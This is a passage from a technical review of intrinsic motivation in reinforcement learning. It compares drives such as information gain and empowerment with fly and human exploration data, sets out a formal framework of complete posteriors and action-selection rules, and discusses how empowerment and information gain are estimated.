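Kutscher and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the direction of a turn from the activity 8 to 15 seconds before it. It was right 66.5% of the time using the flies' brain activity and 60.5% using only their movements. For DIAYN, the figures were 82.1% using the network's internal activity and 74.7% using only its movements. DIAYN was more predictable than the flies on both measures, but the ratio between the measures was about 1.10 in each case. DIAYN's nine runs also varied about as widely as the individual flies, one of which turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left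 27 times and right 543 times. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one way of exploring, and that this variety helps the population explore more widely.

DIAYN had an advantage in this last comparison because it kept a single skill for each run. Its nine runs were therefore like nine individuals, whereas most of the other drives had nine runs of one unvarying agent. An untrained DIAYN network on the same schedule varied much less, so the schedule does not explain the whole result. A fairer test would train several copies of every agent, but Kutscher and colleagues trained each only once. Part of the flies' preference for one side may also come from how the experimenters mounted them on the ball. The classifier reached 79.1% for DIAYN from raw body position and movement signals, so the network's internal activity added only three percentage points.

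### What correlations can show

Both studies compare whole agents, and a drive is only one part of an agent. The four empowerment agents were poor models of a fly, but that may be because of how they estimated empowerment or because each was trained only once. DIAYN's success may likewise be due to something other than its drive.

The Crafter agents provide a check on the human results because their designers knew which reward each one had. APT agents were rewarded for entropy, yet their measured entropy was lower than that of any other trained group, so anyone using the measurements to identify the entropy-seeking agents would have picked the wrong ones. According to Lidayan and colleagues, the mismatch probably arose because APT estimated entropy from the agent's detailed inputs, where much of the variation is meaningless, while the researchers measured it over simplified states. A high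 value can also be a by-product of pursuing something else, since agents rewarded for achievements had no intrinsic drive, but NovelD agents did not exceed them on entropy or empowerment.

For people, another problem is that the measure of progress overlaps with the quantities it is supposed to depend on. A player who makes a first pickaxe gains an achievement, reaches a new state and discovers a new effect of an action, all with one button press. Skill or enthusiasm would raise all three. Lidayan and colleagues also found that children who voiced goals more often while talking to themselves made more progress, with a correlation of 0.80 among only ten children. They point out that voicing goals may help children explore, or that keener explorers may voice more goals.

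Correlations of this kind can still show that a drive is compatible with what people do, and they can cast doubt on a drive if good explorers score no higher on the quantity it rewards. They also suggest which rewards an engineer might try next. But to find out which drive is at work, an experimenter has to set up situations in which the drives lead to different choices, as they do in the three rooms.

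### Choices that separate the drives

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a setup close to those rooms in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They argue that learning an accurate causal model of the world necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and they tested whether people are sensitive to the control and variety that empowerment requires.

In their first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines on a screen. Each machine had three slots, and dropping a star into a slot produced another star. The first machine always produced stars of the same size. The second produced a large, medium or small star depending on the size of the slot, and the third produced the three sizes at random. The second machine's output has an entropy of 1.58 bits if a person uses the slots equally often, and the third's has the same entropy if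 the random sizes are equally likely. Only the second machine offers any empowerment through the choice of slot, also 1.58 bits.

When Yiu and colleagues then added a fourth, extra-small slot to each machine and asked participants to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the correct slot. The researchers also asked which machine participants would keep for work, meaning to make new things, and which they would keep for play. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the machine with both control and variety. For play, 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and the children's choices were spread evenly over the three machines. More children and more adults chose the random machine for play than for work.

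A second study used two machines in which size and brightness both varied, but each machine's slot controlled only one of these properties. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of 66 children and 80% of 60 adults chose the one whose slot controlled size. The results for brightness were similar.

These experiments show that children and adults can detect control and use it. They are weaker evidence that people seek control for its own sake, because anyone who has to make a particular star needs a controllable machine, whatever their intrinsic motivation. The question about play was the closest to a choice without a task, and the children's answers to it showed no preference for empowerment. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain. That could explain some interest in the random machine, since a child who has seen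 it produce nine stars may still suspect a hidden pattern.

A 1972 study by John Watson, which Yiu and colleagues recount, gives more direct evidence from infants. The infants could set off an effect, such as a moving mobile, by turning their heads. They smiled and cooed when they controlled the effect, but not when the same effect happened independently of them.

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a counterpart to the noise room. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by choosing among three actions at each. A short path led to a goal, two pictures were traps, and a side branch led to a set of 50 pictures, where most actions moved the participant to another picture in the set at random. Like the noisy television, the branch keeps attracting an agent that seeks surprise or novelty, but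 not one that seeks information gain.

The 57 people in the analysis had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each person always reached the same one. Those whose goal was worth 2 francs had reason to look for a better one, and they kept exploring the random branch with no sign of decline. Some people whose goal was worth 4 francs explored it too, although they had nothing more to gain. Poor memory does not explain this, because 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal. A simulated agent that sought novelty reproduced the main patterns, although Modirshanechi and colleagues had fitted it to the same data.

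Empowerment would not have drawn people to the random branch either. At most pictures on the main path, the three actions have three different results, so single-step empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. At a picture in the random branch, a person can only go back or jump at random, which gives 1 bit. Adults who chose a star machine, even for play, mostly preferred control, so the same drive may not guide people's exploration in every setting.

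## How can a drive be stated without saying how the agent infers or chooses?

In the fruit-fly comparison, four agents pursued variants of empowerment and behaved in four different ways. We therefore learn little about an agent from the name of its drive unless we also know what the drive takes as input, what it returns, and what the rest of the agent does. Biehl and colleagues treat a drive as a function that takes the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions and returns a number for each plan. The agent can use any inference method that produces beliefs of the right form, and any rule that turns the numbers into an action.

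Few researchers have compared the theories at this level. In 2025, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* noted that there was still little work on the formal relations between empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy.

### The complete posterior

Suppose an agent is considering a plan $a$, a fixed sequence of actions from now until some horizon. Let $m$ be its memory, $s$ the observations that would follow, and $\theta$ the parameters of its generative model, which describe how the environment works. Some hidden states of the environment are already past ($e_{\text{past}}$) and others are still to come ($e_{\text{fut}}$). For each plan, the model and the memory together determine one distribution over everything the agent does not know:

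$$q(s, e_{\text{past}}, e_{\text{fut}}, \theta \mid a, m).$$

Biehl and colleagues call this distribution a complete posterior because it covers future observations as well as the parameters and hidden states that "posterior" usually refers to. An agent with five possible actions and a horizon of three steps has 125 plans and a complete posterior for each. Together, these posteriors represent everything the agent knows about the consequences of its possible actions.

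Each complete posterior is a product of two factors:

$$\underbrace{q(s, e_{\text{fut}} \mid a, e_{\text{last}}, \theta)}_{\text{predictive factor}} \;\times\; \underbrace{q(e_{\text{past}}, \theta \mid m)}_{\text{posterior factor}}.$$

The predictive factor gives the consequences of the plan for an agent that knows the most recent state, $e_{\text{last}}$, and the parameters, $\theta$. It comes directly from the generative model and stays the same throughout the agent's life. The posterior factor contains what the agent has learned from experience about past states and the parameters, and it changes with every observation. The two factors can be separated because older observations help predict the future only by providing information about $e_{\text{last}}$ and $\theta$.

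In the three-room example, the only unknown parameter is whether the lamp in the second room is always on or always off. The agent stands outside and considers plans to enter a room and press a button. This table gives the complete posteriors for three of these plans, omitting the hidden states.

| Plan | If the lamp is always on | If the lamp is always off |
|---|---|---|
| Noise room, any button | sees light ¼, sees dark ¼ | sees light ¼, sees dark ¼ |
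| Unknown-lamp room, any button | sees light ½ | sees dark ½ |
| Button room, third button | sees third lamp ½ | sees third lamp ½ |

Each row adds up to 1. If the agent visits the second room and finds the lamp on, the posterior factor gives "always on" a probability of 1. Every probability in the right-hand column becomes zero, and those in the left-hand column double. The predictive factor doesn't change, because a lamp that is always on would have looked lit on any visit.

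### A drive as a function

Biehl and colleagues define an intrinsic motivation as a function $\mathfrak{M}$ that takes a set of complete posteriors, $d$, and a plan, and returns a real number. Applying it to the agent's current beliefs gives an action-value function:

$$\hat Q(a) = \mathfrak{M}(d, a).$$

The hat on $\hat Q$ marks the value as an estimate based on what the agent currently knows. The function takes the whole set of posteriors because some drives compare plans with one another. For example, the last row of the table shows what the third button does, but the agent's empowerment in that room also depends on what the other three do.

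The letter $d$ can stand for exact or approximate beliefs. The method of inference affects a plan's value only through the beliefs it produces, so two agents with the same beliefs and the same drive give every plan the same value, even if one used Bayes' rule and the other an approximation.

Three of the drives described earlier take similar forms in this notation. Information gain is

$$\mathfrak{M}^{\text{IG}}(d, a) = I_d(S;\Theta \mid a),$$

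the mutual information between future observations and the parameters. As before, it is 0 bits for the noise room and 1 bit for the unknown-lamp room.

Predictive information divides the future observations into an earlier and a later half:

$$\mathfrak{M}^{\text{PI}}(d, a) = I_d(S_{\text{early}};S_{\text{late}} \mid a).$$

This version differs slightly from the usual one because the plan fixes every action in advance, so variety that comes from the agent's own choices no longer counts. In the earlier example, going through the four buttons in order from a random starting point gave 2 bits. When the plan also fixes the starting point, the agent knows every observation in advance and the value is 0.

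For empowerment, let $A'$ be further actions that the agent could take after completing the plan, and $S_{\text{end}}$ the observation after the last of them:

$$\mathfrak{M}^{\text{E}}(d, a) = \max_{d(a')} I_d(A';S_{\text{end}} \mid a).$$

Empowerment measures how much control the agent would have in the state its plan leads to, so the agent must predict further ahead than the plan itself. With five actions, an agent that scores two-step plans by three-step empowerment compares only 25 plans but needs predictions for 3,125 five-step action sequences.

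Some drives do not fit the definition. Biehl and colleagues considered letting the value depend directly on the agent's memory, but decided that it should depend only on the agent's current model of the world. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity calculates learning progress from a stored list of past errors. Two robots could have the same beliefs after making different errors, and the algorithm would then assign different values to the same action. The maximum occupancy principle does not fit because it assigns value to variety in the agent's own actions, and a plan that fixes every action has none. The formal separation is therefore clearest for drives that can score a fixed plan from present beliefs.

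### A condition that extrinsic motivations also meet

Biehl and colleagues describe their condition as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a motivation to be intrinsic. Suppose a robot values each plan by the probability that its battery sensor will read "full" at the end:

$$\mathfrak{M}(d, a) = d(s_{\text{end}} = \text{full} \mid a).$$

This function takes beliefs and a plan and returns a number, as the definition requires. But it depends on what one particular reading means, so Oudeyer and Kaplan would call the motivation extrinsic. The same is true of the robot whose designer set it a target of 90% "warm" observations. Biehl and colleagues mostly leave out such targets as extrinsic, but note that one could be added to any of the drives they discuss.

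Adding the earlier test of swapping labels would strengthen the condition. The battery function fails this test, while information gain, predictive information and empowerment pass it because mutual information depends only on probabilities. A function that gives every plan a value of 7 would still meet the stronger condition, but it would not motivate anything.

The missing condition does not weaken the case for separating a drive from the rest of the agent. But a preference for a full battery can be separated in the same way, so the separation is not unique to intrinsic motivation.

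### Exact and approximate beliefs

Bayes' rule gives the complete posterior exactly, and most of the computation goes into the posterior factor. An agent that knows how its environment works can keep a running belief about the current state and update it at each step, which takes about a hundred multiplications per step with ten states. An agent that is still learning how its environment works has a harder problem, because it has to assess each possible history as a whole. For example, how likely a door was to stick at step 3 depends on how often it stuck at other steps, and the agent may be unsure when it was at that door.

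With $|E|$ states and $t$ steps there are $|E|^t$ such histories, which gives the $10^{20}$ terms mentioned earlier for ten states and twenty steps. A computer that evaluated a billion histories per second would take about 3,200 years, and each additional step would multiply the time by ten.

Variational inference replaces this sum with a search. The agent chooses a simple family of distributions $r$ with adjustable settings $\phi$, and looks for the member closest to the exact posterior factor. Biehl and colleagues follow a 2015 model by Karl Friston and others, in which the family treats every past state and every group of parameters as independent:

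$$r(e_{\text{past}}, \theta \mid \phi) = \prod_{\tau} r(e_\tau \mid \phi_\tau)\; \prod_{i} r(\theta_i \mid \phi_i).$$

For ten states and twenty steps, the agent now stores twenty lists of ten probabilities, 200 numbers in all, to describe its beliefs about past states. It adjusts its settings to minimise a quantity called variational free energy,

$$F(\phi) = -\log q(s_{\text{past}} \mid a_{\text{past}}) + D\big(r \,\|\, q\big),$$

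where $q$ in the divergence is the exact posterior factor. The first term is the surprise of the observations already in memory. The settings do not affect it, so minimising $F$ also minimises the divergence. The agent can do this without knowing the exact answer, because $F$ can also be written in terms of $r$ and the generative model alone.

The agent then multiplies the approximate posterior factor by the exact predictive factor. The result has the same form as an exact complete posterior, so the same function $\mathfrak{M}$ can score it. Biehl and colleagues also mention other approximate methods that could supply beliefs, such as belief propagation and sampling.

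Treating past states as independent can distort beliefs. Suppose an agent wakes up in one of two identical rooms and stays there for two steps. The exact belief gives probability ½ to being in the left room both times and ½ to being in the right room both times. A distribution that treats the steps as independent and is unsure about each also gives some probability to "left, then right". The exact belief rules that out, so the divergence from it is infinite. The closest distributions with independent steps are certain of one room, either left or right, and each has a divergence of 1 bit. Biehl and colleagues warn that variational approximations tend to become overconfident, which can lead to poor decisions.

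The approximation also doesn't reduce the computation needed to look ahead, because the predictive factor is still exact. With four possible observations, ten states and five actions, there are 200 combinations per step, which makes 8 million over three steps and 320 billion over five. The agent therefore needs a short horizon or a further approximation. Looking back also gets slower, because in a widely used algorithm the computation in each round of the search grows with the square of the time elapsed. Biehl and colleagues suggest that some form of forgetting might help.

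In a small enough problem, the exact and variational methods can agree. Mylonas used a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source was either full or empty, and the agent had to visit it to find out which. The two sources changed independently, so a family of distributions that treated them as independent contained the exact answer, and minimising free energy gave the same beliefs as Bayes' rule.

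This allowed drives to be compared without changing the method of inference. Agents that followed the maximum occupancy principle often switched between the two food sources, while agents that followed active inference or empowerment mostly stayed near one. This difference cannot come from how the agents update beliefs, but it may come partly from how they select actions, because the maximum occupancy principle determines its own selection rule, while the active inference agent has a setting for how random its choices are.

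### From values to actions

Once every plan has a value, the agent still needs a rule for choosing. Biehl and colleagues discuss three.

Under the maximum rule, the agent picks the plan with the highest value, carries out its first action, observes the result, updates its beliefs and plans again. With information gain as the drive, the three rooms have values of 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the agent always enters the unknown-lamp room. After the visit, all three values are zero, and the agent needs a way to break the tie.

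The softmax rule makes better plans more likely without excluding the others. It is the same rule as Boltzmann exploration:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\kappa \hat Q(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\kappa \hat Q(b)}}.$$

The sum runs over all plans $b$, and the precision $\kappa$ determines how strongly the agent favours plans with higher values. At $\kappa = 0$ it chooses at random. In the example, it enters the unknown-lamp room with probability $e^{\kappa}/(e^{\kappa}+2)$, which is 0.58 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.91 at $\kappa = 3$. As $\kappa$ increases further, softmax approaches the maximum rule.

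Softmax, unlike the maximum rule, is affected by the unit of measurement and the number of plans that begin with the same action. An information gain of 1 bit is 0.69 nats, so at a precision of 1, switching from bits to nats lowers the probability of entering the unknown-lamp room from 0.58 to 0.50. The number of plans matters because the agent calculates an action's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that start with it. If the noise room had eight useless buttons instead of four, twice as many plans would lead there, and the probability of entering the unknown-lamp room would fall from 0.58 to 0.48.

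Engineers often use softmax to encourage exploration. Biehl and colleagues point out that this should often be unnecessary with an intrinsic motivation, since many such drives already make the agent explore. They also offer another interpretation of softmax, in which precise choices take effort and a lower precision means they take more.

The third rule, Thompson sampling, introduces chance earlier. The agent draws one possible state and one set of parameters from its posterior factor, then values its plans as if both were true. In the three rooms, it might draw "always on" one time and "always off" another.

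Thompson sampling cannot be combined with information gain. Once the agent assumes that the lamp is always on, it has no uncertainty about the parameters, so every plan has an information gain of zero. Biehl and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling rules out any drive that depends on beliefs about parameters. Drives that depend only on future states and observations can still be used, though their values may change.

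The next table shows each rule applied to the rooms. The softmax columns give the probability of entering the room that the maximum rule selects. In the Thompson column, the agent takes the plan with the highest value under the parameters it has drawn.

| Drive | Maximum | Softmax, precision 1 | Softmax, precision 3 | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Unknown lamp | 0.58 | 0.91 | No preference |
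| Predictive information | Unknown lamp | 0.58 | 0.91 | No preference |
| Empowerment | Buttons | 0.79 | 0.995 | Buttons |

Predictive information is still well defined under Thompson sampling, but the unknown lamp loses its 1 bit, which came only from the agent's uncertainty about it. Empowerment keeps its 2 bits because the agent already knows what the buttons do. The parts are therefore exchangeable only within limits, because Thompson sampling restricts the drive, whereas the maximum rule and softmax work with any action-value function.

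### The universal agent as a special case

The knowledge-seeking agents described earlier come from universal reinforcement learning, whose agents weigh hypotheses about what they will observe next and need not represent hidden states separately. Biehl and colleagues show that a finite version of these agents' beliefs is still a special case of the complete posterior.

Here the state of the environment is the entire history of observations and actions. The agent remembers this history perfectly, so the past state is no longer hidden. The next state is the old history with one action and one observation added. Since the agent chooses the action, only the observation remains to be predicted. The model no longer needs a separate part describing how states produce observations, and the posterior factor reduces to beliefs about $\theta$. Each value of $\theta$ corresponds to one hypothesis $\nu$,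 and the probability of that value is the weight $w_\nu$.

The agent's prediction is then the mixture $\xi(s) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(s)$ given earlier, and each observation changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(s)}{\xi(s)}.$$

For the coin from the drawer, this is the same calculation as before, so one head raises the weight of the two-headed hypothesis from ½ to ⅔.

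The sum over hidden histories is no longer needed, but each hypothesis now has to predict the next observation from everything that has happened so far. A broad set of such hypotheses can be too large to work with.

Aslanides and colleagues implemented knowledge-seeking agents that differ from the standard Bayesian agent only in the utility function, which uses information gain or surprise instead of reward. They also implemented BayesExp, which uses two utility functions with one set of beliefs. It normally pursues reward, but when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, it pursues information for a while.

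The survey also includes an agent that uses Thompson sampling to pursue an ordinary reward. It draws one hypothesis and acts on it until only a small share of the discounted future remains, then draws another. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a share of 5%, the agent acts on each hypothesis for 299 steps, which gives it time to test the hypothesis properly.

The remaining difference is that universal agents choose among policies, which can react to new observations, while Biehl and colleagues score fixed plans. Suppose a lamp shows which of two doors is unlocked. A plan to look at the lamp and then try a particular door, chosen in advance, succeeds half the time, while a policy of looking at the lamp and then trying the door it indicates always succeeds. An agent that scores fixed plans replans at every step, so it can still change its choice of door after looking, but it does not take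 this into account when deciding whether to look. According to Biehl and colleagues, scoring fixed plans is usual in active inference.

### The drive as a reward

A second way to keep a drive separate from the rest of the agent is to use the self-computed reward described earlier. This works with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms and does not require complete posteriors. Oudeyer and Kaplan call it "one possible cognitive architecture" for their measures and name Q-learning and Sarsa as algorithms that could do the learning.

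In *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow (2018) read Oudeyer and Kaplan as assuming, in their classification, that any reinforcement learning framework could turn the signals into behaviour. They also describe how Schmidhuber divides a typical system into a model that predicts, a scheme that rewards the model's progress, and a learner that maximises future reward. These parts correspond roughly to updating beliefs, valuing outcomes and choosing actions.

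In Biehl and colleagues' scheme, the agent scores a plan before acting, so it has to predict the consequences, whereas on the reward route it can act first and then score what happened. Drives such as learning progress depend on a record of past errors, so they suit the reward route but do not fit Biehl and colleagues' definition.

A reward is also not the only way to use the signal. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 18 methods in which the agent learns a model of the world, and found three uses:

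- Seven methods add an intrinsic reward to the task reward. This is simple, but it changes the problem the agent is solving.
- Six train a separate exploration policy on the intrinsic reward alone. The data it collects can then help the agent learn a task.
- Seven use the signal or the structure of the model to set goals for the agent to practise.

The numbers add up to 20 because two methods both explore separately and set goals, so they are counted twice. Signals based on the model's uncertainty or error appear in all three groups, so the same kind of drive can enter an agent at different points.

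Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, gave two drives, curiosity and empowerment, to the same learner. They used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns a single best action for each state, and noted that other algorithms would also work. The approximate empowerment reward increased with the spread of the states predicted to follow random actions, and decreased with the error in predicting the result of the agent's actual action.

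Their curiosity reward compares two predictors. Both try to predict the next state from the current state and action, but the second also knows which action the agent will take after that. The reward is

$$r = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_f \rVert - \alpha\, \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_k \rVert,$$

where $\hat s_f$ is the first prediction, $\hat s_k$ is the second, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second error. If the first predictor is wrong by 3 and the second by 1, the reward at $\alpha = 1$ is 2. At $\alpha = 0$ only ordinary prediction error remains. Because both predictors keep learning, the same experience earns a different reward later on, and Magrans de Abril and Kanai rescale the rewards after every episode to compensate.

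This reward cannot be fully separated from action selection. It is meant to approximate the mutual information between the next state and the action the agent will take there. That action reveals something about the state only because the agent's policy depends on the state. If the policy chose actions at random, regardless of the state, the mutual information would be zero everywhere. Replacing the policy therefore changes the reward itself as well as how the agent acts on it.

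## Does the choice of machinery change what the agent does?

If a drive is separate from the rest of the agent, computing it with a different algorithm should not change what the agent values. Empowerment is a good test because researchers have computed it by counting outcomes, by searching and by training neural networks. In small worlds, they can compare the results with exact values.

### Exact empowerment

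An agent with a model of a small world can calculate empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. The algorithm looks for the distribution over action sequences that carries the most information into later observations. Jung and colleagues describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its own outcomes and the average outcomes of all sequences.
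3. Make sequences with a large divergence more likely, using the rule $p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{D(a)}$, where $D(a)$ is the divergence in nats.
4. Calculate the mutual information under the new probabilities, and repeat from step 2 until it barely changes.

Suppose one button always turns a lamp on, and another turns it on half the time. If the agent presses them equally often, its actions carry 0.311 bits of information about the lamp. The reliable button has a divergence of 0.42 bits and the unreliable one 0.21, so the first round changes their probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46. Further rounds bring them towards 0.6 and 0.4, where the information reaches its maximum of 0.322 bits. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026), a paper on communication channels, notes that repeated rounds always converge to the true capacity.

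*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that one round is enough in a deterministic world. Each sequence's weight is then inversely proportional to the number of sequences that lead to the same outcome. If two of three buttons light the same lamp and the third lights another, the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½.

The computation grows with the number of action sequences times the square of the number of states. With five actions, five steps and 400 states, the product is 3,125 × 160,000, or 500 million. If the agent sees a 20-by-20 black-and-white image, there are $2^{400}$ possible states, which is far too many for the exact method to handle.

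### Searching for the bridge

In a deterministic world, the agent only has to count the outcomes it can reach, but this takes too long over many steps. Earlier programs tried random action sequences, which can miss places that few sequences reach. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) used a search that grows a tree of action sequences from the current state. It favours branches that have produced many new outcomes per visit, with a small bonus for rarely visited ones. When time runs out, the agent takes the first action whose branch contains the largest number of different outcomes.

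They tested the search in a world of blocks, where an agent with 12 actions could move, dig and build. If lava killed the agent, its actions no longer had any effect. In 1,000 small random worlds, an exhaustive search over four steps needed 22,621 simulated moves. With fewer moves, every method did worse, but the versions with tree search generally found the best action more often than random sampling did. With the fewest moves, all the methods found it only about a quarter of the time, close to chance.

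In a harder test, the agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Ten steps allow about 62 billion action sequences, but the agent could simulate only 10,000 moves. It started towards the bridge in 2% of 100 runs with random sampling, less than 5% with plain tree search, and 52% with a version of tree search that had three additions.

All these agents had the same model of the world and took the action with the highest score, yet most stayed on the platform. The approximation can therefore determine what an agent does. One addition in the successful version also counted the states the agent passed through, as well as those where it ended up. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that this is a somewhat different quantity from empowerment, so part of the improvement may have come from changing the drive rather than estimating it better.

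### Guessing the action from its result

To estimate empowerment from camera images, researchers use the symmetry of mutual information. Actions reveal as much about outcomes as outcomes reveal about actions, so a neural network can learn to guess the action sequence $a$ from the starting state $e$ and the later observation $s$. If $q(a \mid s, e)$ is the probability that the network gives to the actual sequence,

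$$I(S;A \mid e) \;\ge\; H(A \mid e) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s, e)\right].$$

The right-hand side is called a variational bound. A network that guesses poorly can only make it too low. If each of two buttons reliably lights a different lamp, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. A network that assigns the right button a probability of 0.9 gives an estimate of $1 + \log_2 0.9 = 0.85$ bits.

Belikov (2026) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* why guessing the action is easier than predicting the outcome. In a grid world, an agent can move from a cell to any of several neighbours, but only one action leads to each neighbour. With images, there are far more possible outcomes.

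Mohamed and Rezende checked the bound against the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in worlds with at most 400 states. The network saw only images. Both methods found the highest empowerment at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world the correlation between the values was 1.00, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. Presumably the approximate values rose and fell with the exact ones but differed somewhat in size. Such a difference would not affect an agent that always takes the best option, though it could affect an agent with a softmax rule.

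The network also worked where empowerment could not be calculated exactly. In a maze filling with lava, the agent saved itself by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor. This is sensible behaviour for an agent that values empowerment, but there were no exact values to compare the network's estimates with, so it does not show how accurate they were.

Mohamed and Rezende's agent learned from its own experience, without a model of the world. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) applied the same bound to a learned model, which made it possible to calculate how a small change in the action distribution would affect the estimate. Karl and colleagues then trained a separate policy to move towards states with high empowerment, so the agent did not have to plan while acting. Biehl and colleagues cite the agent's good performance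 at balancing a two-legged walker without an external reward.

Shah and colleagues use a faster approximation for smooth physical systems. They treat each action as a small push whose effect is proportional to its size, and add some noise to the sensors. A standard method called water-filling then puts most of the agent's limited effort into the directions where it has the most effect.

The pendulum provides the best evidence that these methods measure the same thing. Jung and colleagues allowed only a few motor settings, Tiomkin and colleagues used the small-push approximation, and Karl and colleagues used neural networks with continuous actions. All three groups found that the upright position had high empowerment.

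*C-STEP* (2026) helps to explain this agreement. Continuous systems need some noise to keep empowerment finite, but the paper shows that this noise lowers every state's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. With a single sensor and very little noise, halving the noise adds about 1 bit to every state's score. The change should be equal across states only while the noise is small compared with the effects of the agent's actions, because heavy noise hides small effects before large ones.

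Researchers can also change how the agent selects actions. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) uses empowerment to score candidate action sequences and combines this score with four planning methods. These range from trying random sequences to repeatedly refining the best ones. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) instead trains a policy on empowerment before the agent receives a task.

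### Estimates that change the drive

Some shortcuts measure something other than empowerment. One replaces the best possible distribution over actions with the agent's own policy. If the agent in the earlier button room example always presses the same button, this measure gives 0 bits, although the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. Belikov calls this on-policy empowerment and notes that it can never exceed true empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a similar measure, averaged over the states that an agent actually visits. Such measures describe how much control the agent exercises, and they change whenever its policy does.

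A less obvious error can occur when a network is trained to distinguish real outcomes from false ones. Programmers often create the false examples by shuffling outcomes within a batch of experience, but this mixes outcomes from different starting states. The network can then identify a real outcome without using the action. Suppose an agent spends half its time locked in one cell and half in another, and its actions have no effect. Its empowerment is zero, but the shuffled estimate is 1 bit, because the starting cell predicts the outcome. Belikov warns that an agent with such a reward may settle in a few predictable states. The remedy is to compare outcomes that could have followed the same starting state.

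Adding up the effects of single actions can also give the wrong total. In another of Belikov's examples, the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and then sees a 1 only if the two choices differed. If the agent forgets one choice, the other has no visible effect, so the sum is 0 bits. But together they determine the result, which gives 1 bit.

### Three ways to estimate information gain

Calculating information gain exactly requires a list of hypotheses with a weight for each, as in the universal agents described earlier. A robot with a neural network has no such list, so it needs a substitute.

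One substitute is a Bayesian neural network, as in VIME. After each update, the agent receives a reward based on how much its distribution over the network's weights has changed. This distribution is approximate because it has to be simple enough to update quickly.

An ensemble is a cheaper substitute. The agent trains several networks to predict the same thing and seeks situations in which they disagree. Latyshev and Panov point out that, unlike prediction error, disagreement does not require the agent to know what actually happened, so it can be calculated for imagined actions. They describe two versions. Plan2Explore uses the variance of the predictions, while MAX uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for $N$ equally weighted networks is

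$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\nu_i \,\|\, \xi).$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ and $\xi$ is the average prediction. This is the formula for the universal agent's information gain, with the networks as the hypotheses. It would be exact if these networks were the only possibilities, but they never are, so it is an approximation.

In the three-room example, one look at the unknown lamp is worth 1 bit. If four of five networks happen to predict "on" and one predicts "off", their disagreement is 0.72 bits. If all five give each reading a probability of ½, the disagreement is zero, and the agent treats its own ignorance as noise. An ensemble therefore works only if its members make different guesses about what they have not yet seen. Variance has another drawback, which it shares with prediction error, in that it depends on the units of measurement.

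### Beliefs that leave out uncertainty

Biehl and colleagues' definitions don't specify a method of inference, but some methods drop part of the agent's uncertainty, which can change what the agent values.

An agent that keeps only its best guess about the unknown lamp expects to learn nothing from looking at it. Its expected information gain falls from 1 bit to 0, the same as in the other two rooms, so it has no reason to enter. Thompson sampling has the same effect, as described earlier.

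Overconfidence weakens the drive but doesn't remove it. If the agent gives "on" a probability of 0.9 without good evidence, it expects to gain 0.47 bits. It still prefers this room to the other two, but it would now prefer any place that offers 0.5 bits. Under a softmax rule with a precision of 3, the probability that it enters the room falls from 0.91 to 0.67.

Overconfidence makes the room less attractive in advance, but it increases the average reward of an agent that rewards itself after looking. Finding the lamp on changes this agent's beliefs by 0.15 bits, and finding it off changes them by 3.32 bits. Over many such lamps, half of them on, the average is 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent with accurate beliefs.

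Empowerment does not need uncertainty in this way, but it depends on how the agent handles the uncertainty it has. Suppose two buttons light two lamps, and the agent does not know which button lights which. If it averages over the two possible wirings, it predicts that each button lights each lamp with probability ½, so its empowerment is 0. If it samples one wiring and treats that as true, its empowerment is 1 bit.

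This difference can change which room the agent chooses. Suppose another room has two buttons that work as labelled nine times in ten, which gives 0.53 bits. The agent that averages will choose this room, while the one that samples will choose the room with the unknown wiring. Longer plans do not help the agent that averages, because in Biehl and colleagues' formula the value of a plan also averages over what the agent would see along the way. Pressing a button to learn the wiring therefore adds nothing to the plan's value.

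Both answers are reasonable. The agent that averages measures the control it can use now, while the agent that samples measures the control it could have once it knew the wiring. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) favour the second measure in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, arguing that an agent should seek states where it expects to have the most control after learning. The agents agree after a single press, because it reveals the whole wiring.

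### Learning progress depends on the learner

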